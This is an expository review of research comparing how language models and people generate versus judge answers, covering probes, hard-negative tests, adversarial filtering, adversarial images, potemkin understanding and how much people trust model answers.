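Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked inside the model for information about the quality of an answer. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which the next layer uses. A probe is a simple program that learns to predict something from these numbers. If a probe can predict an answer's quality, the hidden state contains information about that quality, whether or not the model uses it in its reply.

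Li and colleagues had one model solve mathematics and science problems and had DeepSeek-V3, a much larger one, score the solutions for qualities such as logic and factual accuracy. They then asked four small models to score the same solutions, and trained probes on each small model's hidden states to predict DeepSeek-V3's scores.

The probes usually did much better than the replies. At separating solutions with good logic from those with bad logic on one set of maths problems, Qwen3-1.7B's replies scored 51 and its probe scored 84. A perfect judge would score 100, and a program that called every solution bad would score about 45. For Llama 3.1 8B, the largest of the four models, the gap was sometimes small. At judging how informative the same solutions were, its replies scored 87 and its probe scored 88.

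The comparison favours the probe because it learned from hundreds of scored examples, while the model had only its instructions. But extra training alone doesn't explain the result. When the researchers trained the smallest model on the same examples, it scored 45 for logic on these maths problems, against 79 for its probe. Training a whole model on so few examples often fails, however, so this comparison isn't decisive either.

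A more serious doubt is about what the probes had learned. When Li and colleagues trained them on one set of maths problems and tested them on another, the scores ranged from 24 to 63 and averaged about 46, no better than calling everything bad. The probes may have relied on clues that happened to go with high scores in one dataset, like the program that passed multiple-choice tests without reading the questions. The probes also predicted DeepSeek-V3's judgements, which can be wrong.

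Li and colleagues propose that evaluating takes much less capacity than generating. Their experiments don't test this, because they don't measure how well the small models themselves solve the problems. The results do support the narrower claim that a small model's reply can leave out useful information that the model has computed.

This helps explain why GPT-3.5 could answer a trivia question and then accept a wrong answer to it. The grading prompt did not require the model to recall its own answer before judging the one it was shown. This problem is also easier to fix than a lack of knowledge. A developer could have the model solve the problem before it judges, or read its probabilities instead of its reply.

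### Does reasoning close the gap?

If models fail to use what they know, writing out their reasoning before they answer should help. Li and colleagues report that with written reasoning, Alpaca-30B's consistency between generating and judging rose from 54% to 63% on arithmetic, and from 50% to 71% on a puzzle in which the model had to change one number in a sum to reach a new total. So even in 2023, reasoning seems to have made the same model's answers and judgments agree more often, though many contradictions remained.

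Developers often train modern reasoning models on problems whose answers a program can check, rewarding them when the final answer is right. This training could make the models better judges, because a model that can solve more problems can check more answers by solving the problems itself. It may also learn to catch its own mistakes as it works, since doing so earns more reward.

But the reward depends on the final answer, so a model could earn it without learning to judge anyone else's work. The training might widen the gap between generation and judgement by improving generation faster. Since no program can check whether a story is surprising, such training gives little reason to expect better judgement of fiction.

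In Sieker and Zarrieß's study, whether GPT-5 judged as well as it generated depended on the task. On deduction, it scored at or near 100% in both roles. It completed all the "a sun" sentences correctly but was 14 points less accurate at judging them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also completed them all correctly and was 18 points less accurate at judging. Most of the weaker models judged these sentences better than they completed them, so in the strongest models the gap reversed instead of closing.

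This may have little to do with checkable rewards, because GPT-5 differs from the older models in many other ways. The reasoning models tested in *Chronologic* could usually reject their own poor imitations of old prose, but that result has the same problem. None of these studies measures both generation and judging in the same model before and after training on checkable rewards.

### Which explanations have evidence?

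The best-supported explanation is that models often don't use information they have learned when they are asked for a judgement. Hu and Levy's comparison is the clearest evidence, because it measures the same model in two ways without training it further. The probes and the trivia grades also support this explanation. But it can't account for every bad judgement, since sometimes a model hasn't learned the relevant information.

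There is also good evidence that further training can narrow the gap between generating and judging, but no good evidence that learning to predict text caused the gap. The effects of having many authors and of the amount of text a model is exposed to remain conjecture. Both effects could be real, and they may be hard to tell apart because a larger collection of text usually has more authors.

It is also an open question whether training on checkable rewards narrows the gap, but this would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could have a model answer a set of questions before and after such training, and each time have it judge the same mix of right and wrong answers to those questions. If the training had strengthened the link between generating and judging, the trained model would make fewer errors when judging answers to questions it could solve, including on subjects the training had not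 covered.

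## How do people and models compare on misleading inputs and hard tasks?

Most comparisons between people and models use whatever wrong answers a dataset contains. West and colleagues also deliberately made some wrong answers subtle. They found that people still chose well while the models' accuracy fell sharply, and concluded that people's judgement is harder to mislead.

### Easy and hard wrong answers

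For text, West and colleagues created wrong answers for two datasets, the XSum news summaries and FaithDial, a set of conversations in which each reply has to stick to a given passage. Every question had the reference answer and three wrong ones. The easy wrong answers were reference answers to other questions. For example, when someone asked whether there were any waves away from the ocean, one wrong reply was about courting.

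To make hard negatives, the researchers took the source text, replaced up to two names or similar details with others from the same text, and had GPT-4 write an answer from the altered version. Suppose an article reported that a firm in Leeds had bought one in York. With the two cities swapped, GPT-4 would write a fluent summary in which the York firm had bought the Leeds one.

On XSum, GPT-4 picked the reference summary 100% of the time when the alternatives were easy negatives and 19% of the time when they were hard ones. Its accuracy fell less on FaithDial. West and colleagues report that people's accuracy stayed high with both kinds, but they show the scores only in a chart.

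For images, the choice was between two pictures. In the hard pairs, both came from the same caption, but one contained a mistake. In the easy pairs, the wrong picture came from a different caption. People, CLIP and OpenCLIP all scored at or very near 100% on the easy pairs. The table shows how they did on the hard ones.

| Captions | People | CLIP | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 85.7% | 71.2% | 63.5% |
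| PaintSkill | 98.6% | 63.9% | 70.8% |
| T2ICompBench | 94.0% | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| DrawBench | 100% | 57.1% | 69.0% |

Chance is 50% here, so OpenCLIP's 69% is only about 38% after correction for guessing. CLIP's 57% on DrawBench is about 14%.

People were bound to do well because the researchers kept a pair only if three workers agreed about it, and scored people by comparing the majority choice of three workers with a fourth worker's choice. But this selection can't explain why the programs failed on pairs whose answer was clear to people, with captions as plain as "A green bus and a yellow tree". The programs were worse than people at this, although the size of the gap is uncertain. DrawBench contributed only 42 hard pairs, and the paper's total of 345 doesn't match its counts for the four sets, which add up to 266.

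### Why GPT-4 scored below chance

The XSum result is harder to interpret. With four options, random guessing would score 25% on average, and it would rarely score below 21% if the test had 500 questions, like the others in the paper. A model that couldn't tell the summaries apart would have done better than GPT-4, so something must have drawn GPT-4 towards the wrong ones.

GPT-4 may have chosen wrong summaries because of their style. It had written all three wrong summaries, while the right one was a journalist's opening sentence. The workers in West and colleagues' study often preferred GPT-4's answers to the reference answers, and GPT-4 may have had the same preference. If it chose a wrong summary for its style on a quarter of the questions and picked at random on the rest, it would score about 19%.

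The reference summary may also have been a bad answer, since XSum's reference summaries averaged only 0.37 out of 1 for faithfulness in Zhang and colleagues' study. If this means that 37% of them were faithful, a judge who always recognised a faithful summary and guessed when there was none would score only about 53%.

Some of the "wrong" summaries may have been right. An XSum summary is one sentence long, but the article it summarises can mention dozens of people and places. If the researchers changed two details that GPT-4 then left out of its summary, the summary would contain no error. West and colleagues describe having workers check the wrong images, but they don't mention a similar check for the text. FaithDial's passages are much shorter, so an altered detail is more likely to end up in the reply. This could be one reason GPT-4's accuracy fell less there. West and colleagues instead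 suggest that models make most of their mistakes when the text is long and difficult.

People's high scores are evidence against the last two explanations, because faulty references and accidentally correct alternatives should have misled them too. But people could also have reached the expected answer without checking the facts. Three of the summaries came from GPT-4 and one from a journalist, so a worker could have picked the odd one out, much as a program can pass some multiple-choice tests without reading the questions.

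GPT-4's 100% score with easy negatives did not predict its 19% score with plausible ones. The drop doesn't show that GPT-4 couldn't tell a supported summary from an unsupported one. To test that, researchers would need to have people check all four summaries against the article, and to use wrong summaries from several writers.

### Keeping the questions that a model fails

Test designers often want questions that current models can't answer. One way to get them is adversarial filtering, which means running a model on a large pool of questions and keeping those it gets wrong. The resulting test is useful for measuring progress, but it biases any comparison between that model and people.

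A person and a model might each correctly answer 95% of the same 500 easy questions and 65% of the same 500 hard ones, with their mistakes otherwise unrelated. The model would then fail on about 200 questions, 25 easy and 175 hard. If a test designer kept only those, the model would score 0% on the new test and the person about 69%, a gap that comes entirely from the selection.

If the model's mistakes were only bad luck, it would also score 69% on a second attempt. But a model that tends to repeat its mistakes will keep scoring badly. In that case, the filter selects for the model's real weaknesses and leaves out people's equally real ones, which is as unfair to the model as a test made only of optical illusions would be to people.

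HellaSwag used items selected to be difficult for BERT, which gave people an advantage of this kind, but the advantage shrank as models changed. By 2025, a small model with special training could usually pick the right ending without being given the question.

A fairer report would include scores on the whole pool as well as on the questions that passed the filter. A designer could also add questions that people get wrong and the model gets right. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) argue that claims about an algorithm's performance depend on also rigorously measuring the people it is compared with.

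### Equal ability under unequal conditions

Even an unfiltered set of questions can be unfair if one side takes the test under worse conditions. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that researchers who compare people with machines tend to overlook this. A system may fail because it lacks knowledge, which is a lack of competence, or because something prevents it from showing what it knows, which affects only performance.

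Psychologists face the same problem when they study infants. Babies may drop their toys because they don't know that things fall, or simply because they have poor control of their hands, so researchers instead showed them objects that appeared to float in mid-air. The babies stared longer at these than at objects resting on a surface, as if floating surprised them, so they seem to have known something about gravity despite their clumsiness.

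A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak, but their vocal tracts may be unsuited to it. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. This result made it more reasonable to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

Firestone recommends three ways of making tests fairer to people and machines:

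- **Give the machine human limits.** A program can read tiny differences in brightness that a screen may not display and an eye can't detect. If people don't respond to them, that may reveal nothing about how they recognise objects.
- **Give people the machine's limits.** Many image classifiers have to choose from a fixed list of labels, so a program that calls a striped pattern a "crossword puzzle" has no way of saying that it only looks a bit like one.
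- **Fit the task to each of them.** In one study, people recognised objects in small pieces of photographs until the pieces shrank below a critical size, when their accuracy collapsed. The programs' accuracy declined gradually. But the researchers had chosen the pieces to suit people. When others chose pieces to suit the programs, the programs' accuracy collapsed suddenly too.

Training can hide an ability in a similar way. When shown a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin, many programs answered "elephant", while people answered "cat". After training on pictures in which texture did not indicate the object, the same type of program relied more on shape and answered "cat". This shows that the program could learn to use shape, but it is weaker evidence of what the program could do before, because the extra training may have added the ability.

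One difference between people and models remained after Firestone's checks. In a 2018 study, nine image programs learned to detect whether one shape was inside another, but did little better than chance at telling whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed about six examples, while the best program learned almost nothing from a million. People's sharper eyesight can't explain this gap, and neither can the answer format, since people and programs chose between the same two answers. The result applies to the type of network in the study, and Firestone allows that a different test might show that the programs have the ability.

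Firestone argues that each fair test rules out some excuses for a failure, so a difference that persists becomes more convincing. This is his answer to critics who might object that someone can always blame a failure on the test. He also warns against the opposite mistake of imagining people at their best and machines at their worst. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this bias "anthropofabulation" and describes it as scoring nonhumans against an inflated idea of human competence.

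The hard-negative test also had unequal conditions. For FaithDial, according to the instructions they print, West and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a response without asking it to reason first, whereas a worker could reread the passage and compare it with each option. GPT-4 might have chosen better if it had first written out such a comparison. The result may therefore understate what GPT-4 was able to do, but it is still a useful measure for someone who planned to use it with the same instructions.

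### People looking at pictures made to fool machines

Image programs can make absurd mistakes when someone slightly alters a picture to mislead them, while people usually notice only some faint noise. This is weaker evidence than it seems that people and machines see differently, because researchers design the alterations using a program's internal workings and can't do the same with a brain.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether pictures altered to fool image programs also affect people. They altered pictures until ten programs, which processed each picture through a simulated retina, misclassified them, for example labelling a cat as a dog. Then 38 people saw the pictures for about a fifteenth of a second each and chose between the two animals.

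Any alteration might make a picture harder to recognise, so the researchers also showed pictures to which they had added the same pattern of changes upside down. The upside-down pattern hardly affected the programs. Most people did worse when the pattern was the right way up than when it was upside down: 22 of 35 on cats and dogs, 23 of 32 on broccoli and cabbage, and 16 of 24 on spiders and snakes.

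In another part of the experiment, people had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they had to label a picture of an aeroplane as a cat or a dog, after the researchers had altered it so that the programs would classify it as a dog. More than half the time, people chose the answer that the alteration favoured. The changes therefore pushed people towards a particular answer as well as making the pictures less clear.

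The effect was much smaller in people than in machines. The altered pictures fooled two programs 57% to 89% of the time, though neither program had been used to make them. A later paper, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), reports an experiment of the same design in which people's error rate was probably 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the altered pictures than with the upside-down pattern.

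When people had no time limit, the alterations generally didn't change what they called the object. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that people who have time to look may be more robust because the brain can use feedback between its visual areas, and these programs have no such feedback. Alternatively, they suggest, people may be just as easy to fool, but with different pictures that nobody yet knows how to make.

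#### A small effect without a time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues tested whether subtly altering a photograph affects people's judgements when they can take as long as they like. They showed people two nearly identical versions of one photograph, altered in different ways, and asked which looked more like a cat, for example. The photograph could be of something else, such as an omelette, so neither answer was plainly wrong.

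People tended to choose the version that a program would have chosen. They did so even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels on a 256-level brightness scale, and larger changes had larger effects. Each of the three main experiments had almost 400 participants, enough to detect a very small tendency.

One experiment used pictures altered to mislead a program. With the smallest alterations, people chose the answer the alterations favoured on 52% of trials, where chance is 50%. A second program, which hadn't been used to make the pictures, did so on 85.3%. Corrected for guessing, these figures are 4% and about 71%. People and programs seem to respond to some of the same faint patterns, but people rely on them far less. People made few mistakes when they only had to name the object in an altered picture.

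#### Guessing what the machine saw

Some pictures look meaningless to people, but a program confidently labels them as familiar objects. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019), people saw 48 such pictures and tried to guess which of two labels the program had chosen, with the other label picked at random. They were right 74% of the time. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a surprisingly good guide to a machine's mistakes.

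In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) disagreed. They calculated the average agreement across all of Zhou and Firestone's experiments, some of which are in this table.

| What people had to choose | Agreement with the program | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Its label or a random one | 74% | 50% |
| Its first choice or its second | 62% | 50% |
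| One of 48 labels | 10% | 2% |
| The pattern, out of eight that look like television static, that it gave a certain label | 29% | 12.5% |
| The digit it mistook an altered digit for | 16% | 11% |

For the task with 48 labels, Zhou and Firestone reported that 88% of people agreed with the program more often than chance. But a person counted as agreeing if they chose the program's label for only two of the 48 pictures. By the same method, 45% of blindfolded people would have counted. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels agreed with the program on even half the pictures.

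Dujmović and colleagues then changed the alternatives to the program's label. For one picture, a glowing orange curve that the program had called a volcano, people had to choose between "volcano" and three other labels that also fitted an orange curve, "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Over ten pictures, they chose the program's label 28.5% of the time, where chance is 25%. Another group, who saw random alternatives, chose it 49.8% of the time.

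People's choices therefore depended on which wrong options they were offered, as GPT-4's had on XSum. But the program's label was a mistake here, so people who rejected it weren't judging badly. The experiment shows that they could see the rough colour and shape behind the label but usually couldn't see what gave the program such high confidence in it. Dujmović and colleagues picked the competing labels by eye to be difficult, so neither 28.5% nor 74% is a typical figure.

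#### Newer image programs

Developers can make programs harder to fool by training them on misleading pictures. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared how well six people and several programs classified photographs partly covered by geometric patterns. The programs had to choose from the same ten categories as the people, which is the kind of fairness Firestone recommends. People averaged over 93% accuracy at every level of difficulty. Most of the programs often did much worse, even at the easy level, but one trained to resist misleading pictures did considerably better than the others.

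The researchers had picked this pattern because it was among the most effective against some of the programs, so selection partly explains the human lead, as with adversarial filtering. The sample was also small, with six people looking at 25 pictures per level. The result is good evidence that these programs had a weakness people don't share, but not that people are better with covered pictures in general.

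Programs that are harder to fool seem to rely more on features that people can see. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) altered pictures in ways that barely changed a program's response, then asked people what the pictures showed. People recognised them more easily when the program had been trained to resist misleading inputs.

That doesn't make such programs humanlike in every respect. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found that their internal activity had little in common with activity in the visual areas of monkeys' brains. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) states in its title that programs can resist misleading inputs without categorising things as people do. Resisting one kind of misleading input also may not protect a program from another. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*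 (2026) calls it an open question whether programs that withstand small changes to a picture also withstand the reverse, in which the picture changes a great deal but the program wrongly keeps its original label.

### Hard for whom?

West and colleagues found that the gap between people and models grew as the questions became harder. They defined "hard" by how close the wrong answers were to the right one. Questions with closer wrong answers were much harder for the models and only slightly harder, if at all, for people. If "hard" instead meant that most people fail, the gap might shrink or reverse on the hard questions.

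To find out whether people and a model find the same questions hard, researchers can compare their mistakes on each question. If a person answers a proportion p of the questions correctly and a model a proportion q, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on a proportion

e = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

If they are in fact both right or both wrong on a proportion o, a measure of how far their mistakes coincide is

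κ = (o − e) / (1 − e).

κ is 0 if their failures overlap no more than chance would produce and 1 if they fail on exactly the same questions. Suppose both get 80 of 100 questions right. Those scores alone don't show how many failures they share. By chance, they would fail together on about 4 questions, and the expected agreement, e, would be 0.68. If they fail together on 12, the observed agreement, o, is 0.84 and κ is 0.5.

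Veerabadran and colleagues note that image models trained on more data have become more robust, and that some now cope better than people with certain kinds of visual noise. But the models' mistakes still differ systematically from people's, so similar average scores don't mean that people and models get the same images wrong.

People and models have trouble with some of the same inputs. In Elsayed and colleagues' experiment, people tended to take longer over pictures that fooled the programs, although the difference was statistically clear in only two comparisons. On the common-sense questions that Palta and colleagues examined, GPT-4 and people both did much worse where the answer key was doubtful. But this shared difficulty comes from bad questions and isn't evidence that GPT-4 reasons like a person.

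Some tasks are easy for people and hard for models. Firestone mentions a system that could solve college-level maths problems but failed to add up seven ones. Most of the models that Song and colleagues tested also had trouble checking a small Sudoku. Other tasks are hard mainly for people. A reader who knows all the grammar can still fail to understand a sentence with several clauses nested inside one another, because it overloads her memory.

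A busy reviewer might check a model's answers to hard questions closely and trust the rest. That works if the model fails on the same questions a person would, but the reviewer will miss any failures on questions that look easy.

### How far have later models come?

The 2023 scores are a poor guide to current models. In *Chronologic*, a more recent test that somewhat resembles the XSum one, reasoning models usually preferred an authentic answer to their own poor imitation. After correction for guessing, they scored 42% to 68%, while GPT-4's 19% on XSum becomes −8%.

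Those figures suggest that newer models are less likely to choose machine-written alternatives, but the two tests differ too much to show how much of the improvement is due to better judgement. *Chronologic* had two options instead of four, and its wrong answers had already received low scores, whereas some of XSum's may have been correct. *Chronologic* also has no human scores for the same choice. Rerunning the 2023 questions with checked answers, and with the same time and instructions for people and models, would show whether people still do better than models on subtle mistakes.

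## Is human cognition a sound template for machine intelligence?

West and colleagues concluded that people should be careful about understanding machines by analogy with themselves. People commonly use this analogy in at least three ways. An employer may infer from a model's exam results that it can do a lawyer's work. An engineer may try to build a machine that learns the way a child does. A psychologist may study a model to find out how people think.

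If a model's judgement depends only loosely on how well it generates, an employer can't assume that a model that drafts good contracts will notice a bad one. An engineer then has to decide whether a machine needs the close link between generating and judging that people often show. A psychologist also can't assume that a model that writes well does so by the same process as a person.

### Why exams work for people

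An exam tests a small sample of a subject, yet a student who passes gets credit for knowing the rest. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is usually reasonable. There are countless ways to misunderstand a concept, but people misunderstand it in only a few, and consistently. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions are enough to reveal the mistake.

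The paper puts this in mathematical form. A person's interpretation of a concept, f, gives 1 to every text that the person considers valid, such as a definition or an example, and 0 to every other relevant text. The correct interpretation is f*, and F_h is the set of all interpretations that people might hold. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if it is a smallest set for which

f ∈ F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S ⟹ f = f*.

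No person who misunderstands the concept can answer every question in S correctly. But this holds only for the misunderstandings in F_h. A model with a misunderstanding that no person has could answer all of S correctly and still go wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that looked real only from the front.

Real exams fall short of this ideal even for people, who can cram, cheat or guess. But an exam is still good evidence if most people who pass it would also do well on the questions it left out.

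Inferring good judgement from good writing also depends on the two regularly going together. The two invented systems each wrote 60 of 100 items correctly and judged 70 correctly, but they differ in how often they did both on the same item. Of the 60 items each wrote correctly, System A judged 45 correctly (75%) and System B judged 58 (97%). A correct answer from System B therefore raises the chance that it also judges that item correctly from 70% to 97%, while a correct answer from System A raises it by only 5 points.

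### Defining a concept and misapplying it

To look for potemkin understanding, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models were correct 94.2% of the time. The researchers then tested whether models that had defined a concept correctly could also use it.

| Task | Example | Wrong answers after a correct definition |
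|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether two words are a slant rhyme (an imperfect rhyme) | About 28%, where guessing gives 50% |
| Generate | Invent a game in which one player has a strategy that is always best | 40% |
| Edit | Fill in the missing part of a haiku | 40% |

The paper reports a classification rate of 0.55, which is double the raw error rate, so that guessing scores 1. The rate for generation was 0.40. After correction for guessing, the models were therefore worse at judging examples than at writing them, scoring about 45% at classifying and 60% at generating. But the two tasks used different examples, which may not have been equally hard.

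The paper's opening example shows the reverse, with a model that explained and judged well but generated badly. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, and then wrote lines that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that they didn't.

#### Models that disagree with themselves

A model might apply a concept wrongly but consistently, like the person with the wrong idea of a haiku. To test for this, Mancoridis and colleagues had each model write examples and non-examples of a concept and later classify them. On a scale where 0 is perfect self-consistency and 1 is no better than chance, the models averaged 0.22. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, so neither seemed to have a single stable interpretation of the concepts.

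Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did much better, scoring 0.03 and 0.04. DeepSeek-V3, which shares a base model with DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.13, so training in reasoning may have made the model's answers more consistent with each other. It didn't clearly improve the model's use of concepts, since DeepSeek-R1 made somewhat fewer classification mistakes than DeepSeek-V3 but more editing mistakes.

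#### Would people do better?

The study's main weakness is that nobody measured how often people who can define these concepts misapply them. Mancoridis and colleagues gave examples of mistakes that they thought no person who understood the concept would make. In a LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critic wished for a human baseline but guessed that people would fail less than 20% to 30% of the time. Those figures come from a table whose rates are half the published ones. For generating and editing, the published margins of error are consistent with raw error rates of 40%.

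People sometimes fail to apply a rule that they can state. In Kruger and Dunning's card puzzles, the weakest quarter of students solved almost none, although each puzzle gave them the rule. So a correct definition may not guarantee understanding in people either. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a student who can recite the quadratic formula may not understand it. They therefore simulated a stricter test, which also required several correct classifications, and found that passing it made models only slightly more likely to get all ten further questions right. But that standard is demanding, because someone who is right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, gets ten in a row right only 35% of the time.

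The paper also describes an automatic test in which each model wrote new questions related to ones it had answered correctly, answered them (some deliberately wrongly), and graded its own answers. The grade differed from the expected one 31% of the time. The paper reports double this rate, 0.62, as a lower bound on potemkin understanding, on the grounds that every disagreement means the model made a mistake in at least one role.

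But a model that accepted every answer would score no better than chance, even if it understood every concept. Lin and colleagues found that all their models were too lenient as judges, so leniency may explain some of the 0.62. That would still be a serious fault in a grader, but it isn't the same as misunderstanding the subject.

### What people expect after seeing one answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied what people actually infer from a language model's answers. They asked people how likely a model was to answer a certain question correctly, then showed them its answer to a different question and asked about the first one again. They collected 18,972 such pairs of predictions, with questions from 79 tasks.

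For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds. When they did, the changes followed a pattern that BERT, a small language model, learned to predict fairly well. It predicts that people are more likely to change their minds after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). For example, a mistake on a simple question about colours makes people doubt that a model can do chemistry, but a correct answer does little to reassure them.

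A person who can do chemistry can presumably also name colours, but language models often break such expectations. Llama-2 70B correctly answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy but failed to say which of two actions was clearly wrong, stabbing someone or taking away a child's games. It also tracked the changing positions of players on a football team in one question but failed on another with almost the same wording.

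These surprises mean that a better model can do worse in practice. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can also do advanced calculus but not basic calculus. If users see the second model solve an advanced problem, they may trust it with all three subjects. With equal numbers of questions in each, it will be right 67% of the time, while the first model, which people use only for arithmetic, will always be right.

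Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models with a score that depends on people's confidence in each answer:

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b).

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the person's confidence that it will. A higher α puts more weight on the model's mistakes. Each α corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when her confidence is at least α/(1 + α), which is 99% when α = 99. The researchers divided the average score by the highest possible average to keep the result between 0 and 1.

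GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models (0.569) for a user who needed only 50% confidence, but the worst (0.379) for one who needed 99%. Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, had the best score at 99% (0.392). Vafa and colleagues conclude that people can trust larger models too much where mistakes have serious consequences.

The difference between 0.379 and 0.392 is tiny, however, and could be due to chance, since each score came from 500 pairs of questions. When α is this high, the score mostly reflects people's confidence on the questions the model gets wrong. I estimate from the formula that this confidence was a little over 60% for both models.

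The score also barely reflects that GPT-4 made fewer mistakes, because the division cancels most of that advantage. The clearer result is that people had trouble predicting where either model would fail.

The confidence figures came from BERT's predictions of what people would believe after seeing a single answer. Someone who has used a model for months may know its weaknesses much better. The study also didn't test whether people who see a model write well expect it to grade well. It does show that people extend their trust from one task to related ones, and that language models often do worse than people expect.

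### When a failure is not incompetence

Tests designed for humans can also make a model look worse than it is. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, point out that researchers readily doubt a model's successes but seldom its failures. The paper describes two errors that can result.

A model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested. Firestone made a similar point about comparisons between people and machines. Millière and Rathkopf describe an example in which people did better than language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

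A model may also fail because it does too little computation. One experimental model can repeat its internal processing as many times as the user chooses before it answers. It had to complete a sentence by identifying what was "too big", given that someone needed larger jars. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", but after more it favoured the right answer, "glow sticks". The model hadn't changed, so the early failure didn't show that it lacked the ability.

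It can be hard to tell whether an obstacle is separate from the ability being tested. Some models solve puzzles about patterns in strings of letters but do worse when the alphabet is shuffled. Critics concluded that the models couldn't reason by analogy in general. Defenders replied that the shuffled version requires counting, which the models did badly. Both sides could be partly right, since people also have to count in these puzzles but find it easier.

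A practical reply to Millière and Rathkopf is that someone who uses a model as a grader relies on its verdicts. The model may contain knowledge that its verdicts don't reflect, but that knowledge helps her only if she can extract it.

The other error is to dismiss a method because people don't use it. A program with a general method for addition can add even if no person adds that way, whereas a program that looks up sums in a table of memorised answers can't, because it fails on any sum outside the table. Millière and Rathkopf therefore want researchers to ask how widely a method works rather than how closely it resembles a human one.

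Millière and Rathkopf accept human thought as a starting point but not as a definition. One objection is that human thought is the only standard available, because people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learn from what people write. But if judging well meant judging as people do, no experiment could show that a machine judged well in some other way.

This matters for the studies of models that judge better than they generate. In *Chronologic*, reasoning models may have rejected their own imitations of old prose by noticing signs of machine writing, whereas a historian might ask whether a Victorian could have held the opinion. The models' method may still be useful, but it would fail on a forgery written by a person, so it may not be general enough for a grader to rely on.

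### Should engineers copy people?

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) make the best-known case for copying human cognition. They argue that a machine should start with some of what infants have, including a basic grasp of how objects move and what other people want. It should build models of what causes what, combine familiar parts into new concepts, and use what it learned on earlier tasks to learn new ones faster.

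Their main evidence is how little experience people need. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, had learned from about 100 million games, while Lee had probably played about 50,000. A skilled player can also adapt at once to a board of a different shape or to a rule that the first player to capture a stone wins, whereas AlphaGo would have needed new programming and training.

Lake and colleagues also describe a program in which generating and judging depend on the same knowledge. People who see one example of an unfamiliar letter can both recognise it and write it. The program represents each letter as a series of pen strokes, so it can draw new examples. To recognise a drawing X, it calculates how probable that drawing would be for each possible letter y, using Bayes' rule:

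P(y | X) = P(X | y)P(y) / Σ P(X | y′)P(y′).

The sum runs over all the possible letters. Suppose only two letters are possible and both are equally common. If a drawing has a probability of 0.03 under the first letter and 0.01 under the second, there is a 75% chance that it shows the first. A bad model of how people write a letter would make both drawing and recognition worse.

This program practised on about 150 characters from five alphabets, then recognised new characters from a single example as well as people did. People made mistakes 4% of the time, compared with 23% for the best neural networks of the day after the same practice.

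This is evidence that a human-inspired design can link the two abilities and learn from few examples, at least for handwriting, but it doesn't show that the design is necessary. Lake and colleagues call it perfectly reasonable to build AI without imitating people, and they cite a textbook's remark that artificial flight succeeded once inventors stopped imitating birds. But they doubt that more data and computing power alone would give machines what evolution and learning give people.

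Later language models weaken that doubt. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, cite several studies in which models solved tasks that researchers once thought required humanlike cognition. Lake and colleagues could reply that these models still learn from far more text than a person ever reads. West and colleagues estimate that an average reader would need over 32 years to read Wikipedia alone. The models' success shows that machines can do many of these tasks without learning as people do, but not that they can learn from as little data as people can.

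Copying human cognition also wouldn't guarantee good judgement. People with normal hearing can sing badly, and tone-deaf people can hum a change in pitch that they can't name. A machine that resembled people closely enough might have similar gaps between producing and judging.

A close link between writing and judging is not always desirable. Among the 40 items that each invented system wrote incorrectly, System A judged 25 correctly and System B only 12. A close link makes it easier to infer a system's judgement from its writing, but the system also tends to misjudge the items it writes incorrectly. An engineer who wants a model to catch its own mistakes may therefore prefer writing and judging abilities that fail on different items, as long as both are good.

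### Learning about people from models

West and colleagues advise researchers to study models as "an intriguing counterpoint to human intelligence, rather than as a parallel". A model may produce writing that looks like an expert's through a process unlike any in an expert's mind, so understanding how the model writes may not explain how experts do.

Research on the past illustrates the risk. *Chronologic* mentions behavioural scientists who hope that a model trained on old books could stand in for the people who wrote them. To be useful for this, a model should give suitable probabilities to the many things Victorians might have written, not just write one plausible Victorian sentence.

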